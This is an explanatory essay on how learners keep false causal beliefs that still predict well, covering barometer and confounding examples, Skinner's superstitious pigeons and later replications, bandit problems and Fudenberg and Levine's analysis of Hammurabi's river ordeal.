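# Superstition and causal confusion in learned behaviour: false beliefs that keep predicting well

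## How a belief can predict well and still be wrong about causes

An animal, a person or a computer program can learn to predict its surroundings accurately and still be wrong about what causes what. Psychologists have studied one version of this error, which they call superstition, since the 1940s. Researchers in machine learning, who study programs that learn from data, have studied another, called causal confusion, since the late 2010s. In both cases, the learner treats one of two things that occur together as the cause of the other, and gets good results until the two stop occurring together.

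The textbook example is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in 1969. Falling air pressure lowers the reading on the dial and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm, but the dial has no effect on the weather. In an invented example, the pressure and the dial both fall on the same 30 days out of 100. Storms follow on 24 of those days and on 7 of the other 70. Someone who watches only the dial and the sky will find that a storm follows a low reading 80% of the time and a high reading 10% of the time, so the dial is a good guide to when to hang out the washing.

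Suppose this person comes to believe that the dial causes the weather, and tests this. On each of 200 more days, they flip a coin to choose whether to push the needle low or high. The coin flip is unrelated to the air pressure, so on average the pressure falls on 30 of the 100 days with a low needle, as it does on any 100 days. There are 24 storms on those 30 days and 7 on the other 70, for a total of 31. There are also 31 storms on the 100 days with a high needle.

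| | Days | Storms | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial low, watching only | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Dial high, watching only | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| Hand pushes dial low | 100 | 31 | 31% |
| Hand pushes dial high | 100 | 31 | 31% |

The dial reading is a *correlate* of storms, meaning that it is associated with them in the data, whether or not it causes them. Air pressure is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes the dial reading and storms go together though neither causes the other. Setting the dial by hand according to a coin flip is an *intervention*, a change made from outside so that the dial's usual causes no longer determine its reading. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes an intervention on X as do(X). P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that one sees X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y given that someone sets X. Here P(storm | dial low) is 0.80, while P(storm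 | do(dial low)) is 0.31, the same as the overall rate of storms.

*Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives a medical example of a sign that predicts a disease without causing it. Stained fingers predict lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking, but scrubbing the stains off does not change the risk. An insurer could use the stains to estimate risk, but a health campaign that encouraged people to wash them off would fail. Pearl (2009) points out in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* that if a rooster's crowing caused the sunrise, people could shorten the night by waking the bird early. For forecasting alone, the false belief works as well as the true one, but acting on the supposed cause does not produce the expected effect.

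Moving a barometer's needle by hand is not always an intervention, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the air pressure first and sets the dial to match. The experimenter acts freely but still finds the old correlation. In another example, patients recover because taking a medicine has a placebo effect, although the drug itself is useless. The entry therefore sets four conditions for an intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y. The intervention must control X completely. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as the placebo effect does, and it must not itself be caused by something that affects Y by such a route. Finally, it must leave the other causes of Y unchanged. A coin toss meets all four conditions, but many everyday "tests" fail at least one, and a false belief can survive them.

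### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A longer record would not correct the barometer watcher's mistake about causes, because extra days reduce only the error that comes from a small sample. Ten thousand days of watching would give about 2,400 storms on 3,000 low-dial days and 700 on 7,000 high-dial days. The estimates would be firmer, but they would still be 80% and 10%.

Two causal accounts fit the same record. Pressure moves the dial in both, but in the true account pressure also causes the storm, while in the false one the dial causes it. For every day that anyone has watched, both imply an 80% chance of a storm when the needle is low and a 10% chance when it is not. Their predictions differ only for days when someone lowers the needle by hand, and the record contains no such days, however long it runs. On such a day, the true account gives a 31% chance of a storm and the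 false one gives 80%.

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie explain that a "fork", in which B causes both A and C, implies the same pattern of correlations as a "chain", in which A causes B and B causes C. Data alone therefore cannot separate them, "no matter how large the data", but changing A would change C in the chain and not in the fork. They also give the example of a shop that has years of sales records and wants to know what will happen to sales if it doubles the price of toothpaste. When the price was high in the past, it was high for a reason, perhaps a shortage that raised prices in every other shop too, in which case the records describe customers who had no cheaper place to go.

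Observation alone can sometimes reveal causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem of Pearl's that gives conditions under which probabilities alone determine the causal diagram. The time order of the variables must be known, there must be no hidden common causes, and every combination of values must have some probability of occurring. The theorem also requires two technical assumptions about how causes and probabilities relate. The barometer record fails the third condition because the dial never drops while the pressure holds steady. For someone who has never measured pressure, it also fails the second, because pressure is then a hidden common cause. A less reliable barometer would be more informative. If the needle sometimes stuck, an observer who also recorded the pressure would see storms arrive on days when the pressure fell but the dial didn't move.

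Someone who already knows the causal diagram can also get the right answer without touching the dial:

P(storm | do(dial low)) = P(pressure falls) × P(storm | pressure falls) + P(pressure steady) × P(storm | pressure steady) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The calculation cuts the arrow from pressure to dial and leaves everything else unchanged. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the cut with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. Seeing the sprinkler run for ten minutes is evidence about the season, and hence about rain and slippery pavements, but turning it on for ten minutes is no evidence about the season. But we have to learn which arrows exist from something other than the table of storms, because someone who held the false account would calculate 80% from the same 100 days.

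### Policies and what they believe

Most of the learners discussed here act rather than only watch a dial. A *policy* is the rule, learned or fixed, that an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. For example, "Close the shutters when the dial is low" is a policy. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) define a policy mathematically as a function that gives the probability of taking each available action in each state of the world.

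In *behavioural cloning*, a program acquires a policy by learning to predict an expert's recorded actions from what the expert could see at the time. A housekeeper's log of dial readings and shutter closings could serve as training data, though it would show only when the housekeeper closed the shutters, not why.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) needs no expert. The program tries actions, and training makes those followed by reward more likely. The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number below 1, so that later rewards count for less. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, a *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. An *outcome reward* depends only on the rollout's final result, such as whether the answer is correct. A *reward model* is a second model that scores outputs in place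 of a human judge.

A belief that relies on a correlate can fail under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, point out that behavioural cloning automatically causes some shift, because the expert's actions shape what the program sees in training and the program's own actions shape what it sees afterwards. While the two sets of situations match, relying on a correlate does no harm, because the correlation still holds. When they differ, the harm depends on *coverage*, which is how much of the range of situations met in use is present in the training data. The 100 barometer days cover every kind of day except those on which the dial and the pressure disagree.

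An agent that follows a rule about shutters can have beliefs under the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), which refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. The belief is false if the proposition is false. In the paper's example, an agent must decide whether to attack an opponent whose strength it cannot see. It holds back, as it would if it saw that the opponent was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the opponent was weak, so it believes that the opponent is strong. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which takes the definition from earlier work by Ward and colleagues, notes that if an agent would behave the same way whether a proposition were true or false, its behaviour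 cannot show whether it believes the proposition. The way to test for this is to change the inputs and see whether the behaviour changes.

Closing the shutters when the dial drops is sensible whether the dial causes storms or only accompanies them, so we can't tell from ordinary days which of these the policy "believes". We can learn more on a day when a child pushes the needle down. If a policy can see the child and closes the shutters anyway, it is acting as though the dial itself mattered. A policy whose only input is the dial reading will also close them, but it can't tell that the child moved the needle. Saying that this policy believes the dial causes storms is shorthand for saying that its action would make sense only if the dial did cause the storm.

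The definition also has to be extended somewhat, because it concerns facts that an agent could observe, and nobody observes causation directly. In this extended sense, a policy's *belief* is what it treats as true about causes, inferred from how it acts when conditions change. Calling this a belief implies nothing about whether pigeons or programs have inner experience.

### Three forms of the error

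*Superstition* is behaving as if one's own action produced a result that would have come anyway. A villager who rings a bell in every storm to make it stop will find that the storm always ends. It would also always end without the bell, but the villager has never tried not ringing it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner published the classic report of superstition in 1948, describing pigeons that went through odd routines while a timer delivered their food regardless of what they did.

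In *causal confusion*, the learner relies on a correlate, often an effect, as if it were the cause. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification. Their main example is a driving program that brakes when the dashboard brake light comes on, although the light is a consequence of braking. The barometer watcher who sets the needle high to keep the rain off makes the same kind of mistake with a side effect of the air pressure.

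*Policy confounding* is harder to spot, because the correlation exists only as long as the agent keeps following the same policy. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, describes an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies in the printer room. It can reach the coffee machine through the printer room, but a direct corridor is shorter, so it enters the printer room only to make copies. When something blocks the corridor, the robot goes through the printer room for coffee and comes back with a photocopied paper. Its usual route had made being in the printer room a reliable sign that somebody wanted copies.

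Suau defines the error as a gap between seeing and doing, much as in the barometer case. Write Φ for the part of the situation that the agent attends to, here its location, and π for its policy. The policy confounds Φ if, for some situation s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

where R is the reward. The left side is the reward for making copies when the robot has reached the printer room by its usual habits. The right side allows for every way in which it might have come to be there, including on a coffee run. A similar gap in what happens next, as opposed to the reward, also counts.

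This case differs from the brake light in where the correlation comes from. In imitation learning, as Suau notes, the learner does not help create the correlation that misleads it. In the brake light example, the driver and the car's wiring created it before training began. Suau and colleagues draw a similar contrast with experiments whose designers deliberately plant a misleading feature in the training environment. An RL agent can produce a misleading correlation through its own behaviour, even when no demonstrator or designer has introduced one. It starts by trying many actions, then settles on a policy and meets a narrower and narrower set of situations. More training then supplies more data of the same kind, because the agent generates the data itself.

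The forms overlap. The villager's superstition also survives because the villager always rings the bell, and one storm without it would be enough to cast doubt on the belief. The forms still differ in that the villager is wrong about what an action does and the robot is wrong about what a location means.

### Four questions for each case

Pigeons, villagers and language models are hard to compare, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each: what the learner believed, why the belief predicted well, what broke the correlation, and who broke it. In the barometer example, the watcher believed that a falling dial causes storms. The belief predicted well because air pressure affected both the dial and the weather. The watcher broke the correlation by deciding to experiment and setting the needle by coin toss.

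The last answer varies most. A corridor may get blocked by accident, or a scientist may block it deliberately. An agent that still tries actions at random may stumble on the break. Often, though, the learner has little reason to look for it. Someone who only wants forecasts already has a rule that works and can leave the needle alone. The villager has a stronger reason to avoid the test, because the villager believes the storm will continue if nobody rings the bell.

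## Skinner's pigeons and what the replications found

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) reduced each pigeon to 75% of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, and left it there for five seconds. Nothing the bird did affected when the food came.

Six of the eight birds nevertheless developed a movement so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting it. One bird turned anticlockwise around the cage two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two birds swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. The other two showed no clear habit. None of these movements had been prominent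 before the regular feedings began.

One of Skinner's pigeons, fed once a minute, began by jerking its head to the left. Over many hours the jerk grew into a turn of the whole body, and then into a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner stood the bird on a drum-like sensor that recorded each hop, and then stopped the food. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times before its rate fell to few or no hops in 10 or 15 minutes. When the food resumed, the hop came back. After Skinner stopped and restarted the food a second time, the bird began walking about the cage instead, and the hop never reappeared.

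Skinner wrote that the bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its movements and the food. He compared the bird to card players who have rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who keeps twisting an arm after letting go of the ball.

### How a chance pairing could feed itself

A reward *reinforces* a behaviour when it makes that behaviour more frequent. Skinner claimed that the reward only has to come soon after the behaviour, even if the behaviour did not produce it. Later writers call this *accidental reinforcement*.

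Suppose the food hopper appears just as a pigeon is turning its head. The bird then turns its head more often, so it is more likely to be doing so when the hopper next appears. Each such coincidence strengthens the habit and makes another more likely. But the bird also turns its head many times without getting food, which weakens the habit through *extinction*, the decline of a behaviour that goes unrewarded.

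Skinner gave no equations, but a toy model shows what the process needs. Let p be the chance that the movement is under way when food arrives. If it is, p rises by a fraction a of the distance to 1. If it isn't, the unrewarded repeats since the last feeding reduce p by a fraction b. The average change per feeding is

p × a(1 − p) − (1 − p) × bp = p(1 − p)(a − b)

so the movement tends to take over when a is larger than b. With p = 0.2, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, one lucky pairing raises p to 0.44, and a second raises it to about 0.61. Luck decides which movement gets the early pairings, so different birds should end up with different habits.

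The time between feedings matters for two reasons. First, when the interval is short, what the bird does at one feeding is likely to resemble what it does at the next. Skinner asked readers to imagine a hundred photographs of the bird, each taken two seconds after the hopper withdrew. Nearly all would show it close to the hopper, facing the same way. Photographs taken after ten seconds would show it all over the cage, doing many different things. Second, a long interval leaves more time for extinction. The birds typically repeated their movements five or six times in 15 seconds. At that pace a one-minute interval would contain 20 to 24 repeats, at most one of them followed immediately by food. Skinner found 15 seconds very effective and a minute much less so, although one bird with an established habit kept it up when the interval grew to two minutes.

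Such a habit would keep predicting well because food arrives every 15 seconds whatever the bird does. P(food within 15 seconds | movement) is 1, and so is P(food within 15 seconds | do(no movement)). But a bird that makes the movement several times in every interval never sees an interval without it, so it never finds out that the food would come anyway.

But Skinner's evidence for the mechanism was thin. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that Skinner's paper doesn't give the number of sessions, explain how the observers identified the responses, or report how close in time each response was to the food. The last omission is serious because the whole explanation depends on that closeness.

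### What the birds did second by second

If Skinner was right, whatever a bird is usually doing when food arrives should become more frequent. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, gave four pigeons food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour, so the data showed what each bird was doing in every second after a feeding.

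With enough training, the behaviour in each interval fell into two parts. *Interim activities* filled the time soon after food, when no more was due. They varied from bird to bird and included turning in quarter circles, flapping the wings and pecking the floor. The *terminal response* began six to eight seconds after food on the 12-second schedule and usually continued until the next feeding. On that schedule, all four birds eventually pecked at the wall that held the feeder as their terminal response.

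How this pecking began is hard to reconcile with Skinner's account. During the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the feeder opening than doing anything else, and this behaviour coincided with food more often than any other. It then stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it, although by Skinner's reasoning it should have grown stronger. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked the wall in any earlier session. None of the four took up a different terminal response once it had started pecking, even over dozens of further sessions.

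The birds' behaviour also followed the actual timing of the food, whatever it implied about the food's cause. The irregular schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds long, so a bird that had waited 13 seconds always had to wait several more. Two birds reduced their terminal response at about that point.

These records also cast doubt on some of Skinner's examples. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of his birds were showing interim activities, which are often more striking than terminal responses. Interim activities seldom happen close to the next feeding, so accidental pairings with food explain them poorly. Skinner's hopping bird, however, was showing a terminal response, since it started hopping 10 to 20 seconds after eating and hopped rapidly until the next feeding.

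### The rival account: food calls up feeding behaviour

Pigeons peck at food and at things that signal food. In an experiment by Brown and Jenkins, a key lit up shortly before grain arrived, and the birds did not have to touch the key to get the grain. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key at least once in 160 trials. Williams and Williams later found that pigeons kept pecking such a key even when each peck cancelled the food.

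In Skinner's cage the signal could be the passage of time. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this explained most of their results, since a pigeon that expects food might well start to peck. But they didn't think it explained everything. For example, their birds pecked at the wall instead of the feeder, and one had a different terminal response until its feeding schedule changed.

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas ran nine experiments to distinguish between the explanations. In the first, they fed four pigeons every 15 seconds, 40 times a day for 20 days. All four soon behaved in almost the same way. They often circled away from the feeder after eating, then came back and stepped from side to side along the feeder wall, bobbing their heads, swinging their necks and bumping the wall with their breasts, but never pecking it. Skinner had listed many of these movements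 as habits of different birds.

| | Body weight | Time between free feedings | Length of training | Main behaviour reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skinner | 75% | Typically 15 seconds | Not stated | Varied between birds |
| Staddon and Simmelhag | 80% | 12 seconds, or 8 on average | More than 70 sessions | Pecking the feeder wall |
| Timberlake and Lucas, first experiment | 77.5% | 15 seconds | 20 sessions | Stepping and bobbing along the feeder wall |

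Timberlake and Lucas then tried to push the birds towards other habits. They trained two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, which gave those movements a large advantage when food began to arrive regardless of what the birds did. Both movements faded, and behaviour along the feeder wall replaced them. In another experiment, they withheld food for 12 sessions, until the birds mostly stood still, and then restarted it. All four birds returned to their old habit. Skinner's bird had eventually developed a new one, which suggested that a new coincidence had reinforced a different movement.

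Rewarding the birds for staying by the feeder made little difference either. When staying there brought food sooner, three of the four spent a slightly smaller share of their time there, because they still walked away after each meal. If accidental rewards had been maintaining the behaviour, reliable ones should have strengthened it.

Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular food triggers behaviour that pigeons already have for finding and obtaining it. To test this, they moved the feeder to a hole in the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds then spent their time walking around it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they search the ground for scattered grain. The same account would also explain why pigeons circle away from a wall feeder. A pigeon that has just found a seed will usually find more nearby, although there were none in this cage.

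The rival account also leaves some behaviour unexplained. The other two birds in the floor experiment still spent time stepping and bobbing at a wall, and Timberlake and Lucas couldn't say what that behaviour is for, though they noted that it resembles the way young pigeons beg for food. They also got only a modest amount of the wall pecking reported in 1971, from a few birds, after using a different breed or training for 50 sessions. But Fernandez and Timberlake (2020) confirmed the main finding in other birds. In *Superstition revisited*, they fed roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens on a timer, and each species showed its typical foraging behaviour, whereas Skinner's account predicts habits peculiar to each bird.

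### The evidence for accidental reinforcement

The best-known result on Skinner's side comes from Neuringer, who reported in 1970 that three earned rewards were enough to start a lasting habit. Pigeons got food for their first three pecks at a key, and they kept pecking when food then came regardless of what they did. *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck-Produced Reinforcements*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one repeat, from 1989, and marks it as successful. The repeat left out a flash of light that had followed each peck in Neuringer's version and might itself have acted as a reward. But food rarely, if ever, arrived at the exact moment of a peck, so "accidental pairing" has to allow for some delay between the two.

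Pecking is also an awkward behaviour to use in tests of superstition, because pigeons will peck a lit key that merely precedes food. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, raise this objection to several of the early studies, including Neuringer's. They add that when experimenters train pigeons to peck for food and then deliver it whether or not the birds peck, pecking generally declines, often almost to nothing. Results with people are no stronger. In one experiment they review, 20 students could pull three levers while rewards came on a timer, and only three developed consistent superstitions.

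A fairer test would use a movement unrelated to eating. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, tracked the heads of three pigeons with two cameras. When food was first free, the birds moved about near the feeder wall, much as Timberlake and Lucas had described. The experimenters then rewarded them for raising their heads into an invisible sphere, three centimetres across, near the back of the cage, which none of them had been seen to do before. When the food became free again, the birds went back to the feeder wall, but two of them regularly moved towards the sphere first, straight after eating. The third did so less consistently.

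Past rewards can leave a useless habit behind, at least early in the interval. Eldridge and colleagues also noticed that the food was not strictly "free". The hopper stayed up for only five seconds, so a bird standing next to it ate sooner and ate more. This gave every bird a reason to be at the feeder wall when the food came, which may partly explain why the birds in these experiments behaved so alike. It supports an explanation based on reinforcement, but it also makes standing by the wall sensible rather than superstitious.

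The most recent defence of accidental reinforcement, López-Tolsa and Pellón's *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* (2025), relies mainly on evidence from rats. Rats fed at intervals often drink far more water than they need, although drinking does nothing to bring the food. López-Tolsa and Pellón argue that closeness in time to a reward is enough to reinforce a behaviour, and that the effect falls exponentially as the delay grows. In one experiment they describe, food came every two minutes and water was available for only 30 seconds of each interval. Rats usually drink soon after eating, but those that had water only in the last 30 seconds came to drink then, at a lower rate.

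Other experiments in the same paper show how much more rats lick when licking actually affects the delivery of food. In one, food arrived every 90 seconds, but a rat could cut the wait to 30 seconds by licking the water spout 30 times. Each of these rats had a partner that got food at the same moments regardless of its own behaviour. The rats with control licked about four times as much as their partners. In a second experiment, food came 30 seconds after a rat's 20th lick, and by the end the rats with control licked about 40 times a minute and their partners about 10. Reward can therefore act on behaviour that happened well before it. But the partners hardly developed the drinking habit in the second experiment, even though they had ample opportunity for accidental pairings of licking and food. Accidental reinforcement seems possible but weak, and it works most visibly on things the animal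 was already inclined to do.

### What would expose the false belief

An experimenter can test whether hopping brings the food by changing what happens with the movement. One way is to prevent the bird from hopping for several feedings, during which the food would come anyway. Another is an omission schedule, which delivers food only if the bird hasn't hopped, so that the bird loses a meal by hopping. Skinner instead stopped the food, which doesn't test whether hopping brings it, because nothing else the bird might try works either. His bird began hopping again when the food first returned.

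*Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* describes three pigeons that habitually pecked an unlit side key during the first stage of a two-stage task. The experimenters suspected superstition and changed the rules so that the second stage could not begin while the bird kept pecking that key. The pecking gradually stopped, and the side preference that had accompanied it did not return when the experimenters restored the old rules. Therapists sometimes give rewards on a timer to reduce problem behaviour, and they have occasionally seen accidental reinforcement too. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, such effects are rare and reverse quickly under an omission schedule.

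Feeding behaviour is harder to change, as shown by the pigeons that kept pecking even when pecking prevented food from arriving. Timberlake and Lucas withheld food from four new birds whenever they lingered near the feeder wall. All four still developed the stepping and bobbing. One soon switched to standing still a little way off, two gave up the habit slowly, and the fourth continued despite losing food. This procedure, called an omission schedule, helps to distinguish the two explanations, because a habit maintained by accidental rewards should fade when it starts to prevent them, while behaviour that food itself elicits may persist.

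A pigeon is unlikely to run either test on its own. On the one-minute schedule, Skinner's bird kept hopping until the food came, so it was nearly always hopping when the food arrived. Skinner admitted that food sometimes came when a bird had not just made its movement. A learner that compared those feedings with the others could work out that the movement was unnecessary. In Skinner's mechanism, though, such a feeding only strengthens whatever else the bird was doing, and the old habit weakens slightly.

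It is also doubtful that the birds believe their movements bring food, even in the behavioural sense of "belief" used here. In *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe trained six pigeons to report whether they had caused an event. A blue key went dark, either in response to the bird's peck or on its own. The bird then chose between two side keys, one correct if its peck had caused the change and the other if it had not. The pigeons did fairly well at this. When the event was a delivery of food, they did little better than chance, perhaps because eating disrupted their memory or turned them away from the keys. But they showed no general tendency to report that they had caused the food, and favoured the right-hand key whichever answer it stood for. This looks more like not knowing what caused the food than like a false belief about it.

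Skinner's experiment shows that animals will fill the time between free meals with useless, repetitive behaviour, which can continue for thousands of repetitions after the food stops. His explanation has held up badly, because the birds' movements are too similar, and too closely related to feeding, for chance pairings to have been the main thing that selected them. Neuringer's pigeons and the trips to the invisible sphere are better evidence of superstition, because in both cases an action that had once produced food continued after it no longer had any effect. The same two explanations are possible whenever rewards don't depend on what a learner does, as when researchers reward language models at random. The rewards may create a habit by accident, or they may bring out one that was already there.

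## The river ordeal: false beliefs that a rational learner keeps

Skinner's pigeons may have been bad at working out what caused what, but a learner that reasons perfectly can also keep a false belief forever if it expects to lose too much by testing it. Economists first met this problem in the pricing of goods. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a seller who doesn't know what customers will pay as a gambler at a slot machine with two arms. Each arm is a price, and the seller can find out what a price earns only by charging it. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild found that a seller who follows the best possible policy is not certain to learn the truth about demand, because experiments cost money and at some point the best policy is to stop experimenting.

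### A good option abandoned for ever

Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.49. The other gives either 1 or nothing, and the probability of getting 1 is 0.7 if the arm is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The learner starts out thinking that good and bad are equally likely, so the expected reward from a first try is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. This is more than 0.49, so even a learner that looks only one step ahead will try the unknown arm.

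Each success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. A success and a failure cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. While the counts are equal, the arm is worth 0.5 and the learner keeps playing it. Once there is one more failure than success, the chance that the arm is good falls to 30% and another try is worth 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the learner switches to the safe arm. Playing the safe arm gives no information about the other one, so the estimate stays at 0.42, even if the true figure is 0.7.

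To find how often a good arm meets this fate, let x be the chance that failures ever take a lead of one. The first try fails with probability 0.3, which is enough on its own. Otherwise the learner is one success ahead and has to slip back by one twice, which has probability x². So

x = 0.3 + 0.7x²

The solutions are 1 and 3/7, and the smaller one applies to an arm that succeeds more often than it fails. The short-sighted learner abandons a good arm with probability 3/7 (about 43%) and forgoes 0.21 per turn from then on.

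The learner reasons correctly throughout. Of 1,000 such learners, 500 have a good arm, and about 214 of those quit. The 500 with a bad arm all quit eventually. Good arms therefore make up 30% of abandoned arms, which matches the probability each quitter assigns to its arm being good. Learners who are too optimistic about a bad arm discover their mistake because they keep playing, but excessive pessimism about a good arm goes uncorrected because it makes them stop. This asymmetry recurs in the rest of this literature.

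A learner that cares about later rewards tolerates more failures, since a good arm would keep producing rewards for a long time. If it quits at a deficit of three, it abandons a good arm with probability (3/7)³, or about 8%, because the arm must fall one further behind three times. The table gives the best deficit at which to quit for several values of γ, the factor by which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value.

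| γ | Lead of failures at which to quit | Chance of abandoning a good arm | Average tries of a bad arm before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 43% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 8% | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3% | 10 |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.3% | 17.5 |

A more patient learner tries bad arms a few more times and is much less likely to settle on the worse option, but the chance never reaches zero. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, note that this holds generally for independent arms. As long as a decision maker discounts the future at all, the best strategy has some chance of settling on the worse option.

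Learning can also stop while the learner is still trying the option it is unsure about. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%. A seller who puts the probability of the second formula at 2/3, and wants the most revenue from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. Because a sale is then equally likely under both formulas, neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's beliefs. The seller correctly forecasts an average of one sale per two customers, but can't predict the effect of changing the price. A price of 1 earns an average of 0.50 per customer, while the best price would earn about 0.54 under the first formula and 0.53 under the second.

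### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people do, calls this condition a *self-confirming equilibrium*. As Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, each player's strategy is the best reply to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens when people play this way. They may be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently. In a *Nash equilibrium*, by contrast, each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do, including what they would do if the player tried something else.

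The villager who rings a bell in every storm fits the definition because he is right that storms end after the ringing and wrong only about what would happen without it. Levine's book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes this as the limit of passive learning. We learn the consequences of what we do just by being there, but we can stay ignorant of the consequences of what we never do.

Acting on a false belief can expose it as false. *Self-confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) gives the contrasting case of a government that wrongly expects a new policy to work. The government adopts the policy, and its failure is evidence against the belief. The government would get no such evidence if its false belief led it to keep the status quo.

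### Why the river works and lightning does not

That leaves open how many false beliefs would survive among people who are willing to experiment. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, study this question using a law of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon in the 18th century BC. In the translation they use, an accused man leaps into the river. If he sinks, his accuser takes his house. If he comes out unhurt, the accuser dies and the accused takes the accuser's house. The law seems to be based on a belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent.

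Fudenberg and Levine ask why the authorities would use a river if people will believe that. They could instead teach that lightning strikes criminals dead, which would deter crime just as well without witnesses or judges.

Their answer depends on who gets to test each belief and how often. They imagine people who grow up with the official teaching and start adult life fairly sure of it, but not certain. These people reason correctly from what they see and care enough about the future to run experiments that will benefit them later.

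The lightning belief doesn't last long in such a society because anyone can test it at any time by committing a crime. Young people commit a few crimes, discover that lightning strikes criminals no more often than other people, and keep committing them for the rest of their lives.

Under the river ordeal, young people also try a few crimes, but witnesses accuse them truthfully and a good share of them drown. They learn, correctly, that crime isn't worth the risk. Witnesses, however, falsely believe that accusing an innocent person is fatal, because they think the innocent always survive the river. A witness can test this belief only after a crime, and crimes have become rare. What a witness learned from a false accusation would be useful only if they saw another crime, which might never happen.

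To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a crime gives the criminal a payoff of 10, a false accusation gives the accuser 10, and punishment has a payoff of −100. Suppose also that half of those who enter the river drown, whether guilty or innocent.

| | What the accuser expects | What happens on average |
|---|---|---|
| True accusation | −50 | −50 |
| False accusation | −90 | −40 |

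The accuser is right about the first row, which describes what accusers do, and wrong about the second. Suppose that people are 80% sure of what they were taught, that γ is 0.99, and that a single trial settles the question. Someone who tests the lightning belief risks a net loss of 90. If the belief is false, they gain 10 now and 10 on every later day, a total of 1,000 after discounting. The test is worth 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 90 = 128, so it is well worth making. A witness who sees a crime on one day in 1,000 risks a loss of 40 by lying. If the belief is false, the witness gains 10 now but only about 1 from later lies. That test is worth 0.2 × 11 − 0.8 × 40, or about −30, so the witness tells the truth and never learns whether the belief is false.

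The difference arises because the witness rarely gets a turn to act. It doesn't depend on how absurd the belief is, and both sets of people are equally patient and equally sure. Fudenberg and Levine express this as a distance from normal behaviour. Committing a crime is one step away from what people ordinarily do, and a false accusation is two, since it needs a crime first. They prove, for a class of simple games, that false beliefs about what happens two steps away can survive even as people become extremely patient, while beliefs about what happens one step away must be accurate enough that nobody could gain by changing their behaviour.

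The river ordeal threatens accusers as well as criminals, and only that threat keeps accusers honest. Fudenberg and Levine consider a version of the game in which the court simply believes the accuser and punishes whoever is named. Accusers then know they run no risk, so they lie whenever they benefit from it. Criminals have nothing to fear, and crime returns. In an earlier version of the work, *Steady State Learning and the Code of Hammurabi* (2004), Fudenberg and Levine concluded that the law uses as much superstition as patient, rational people will tolerate.

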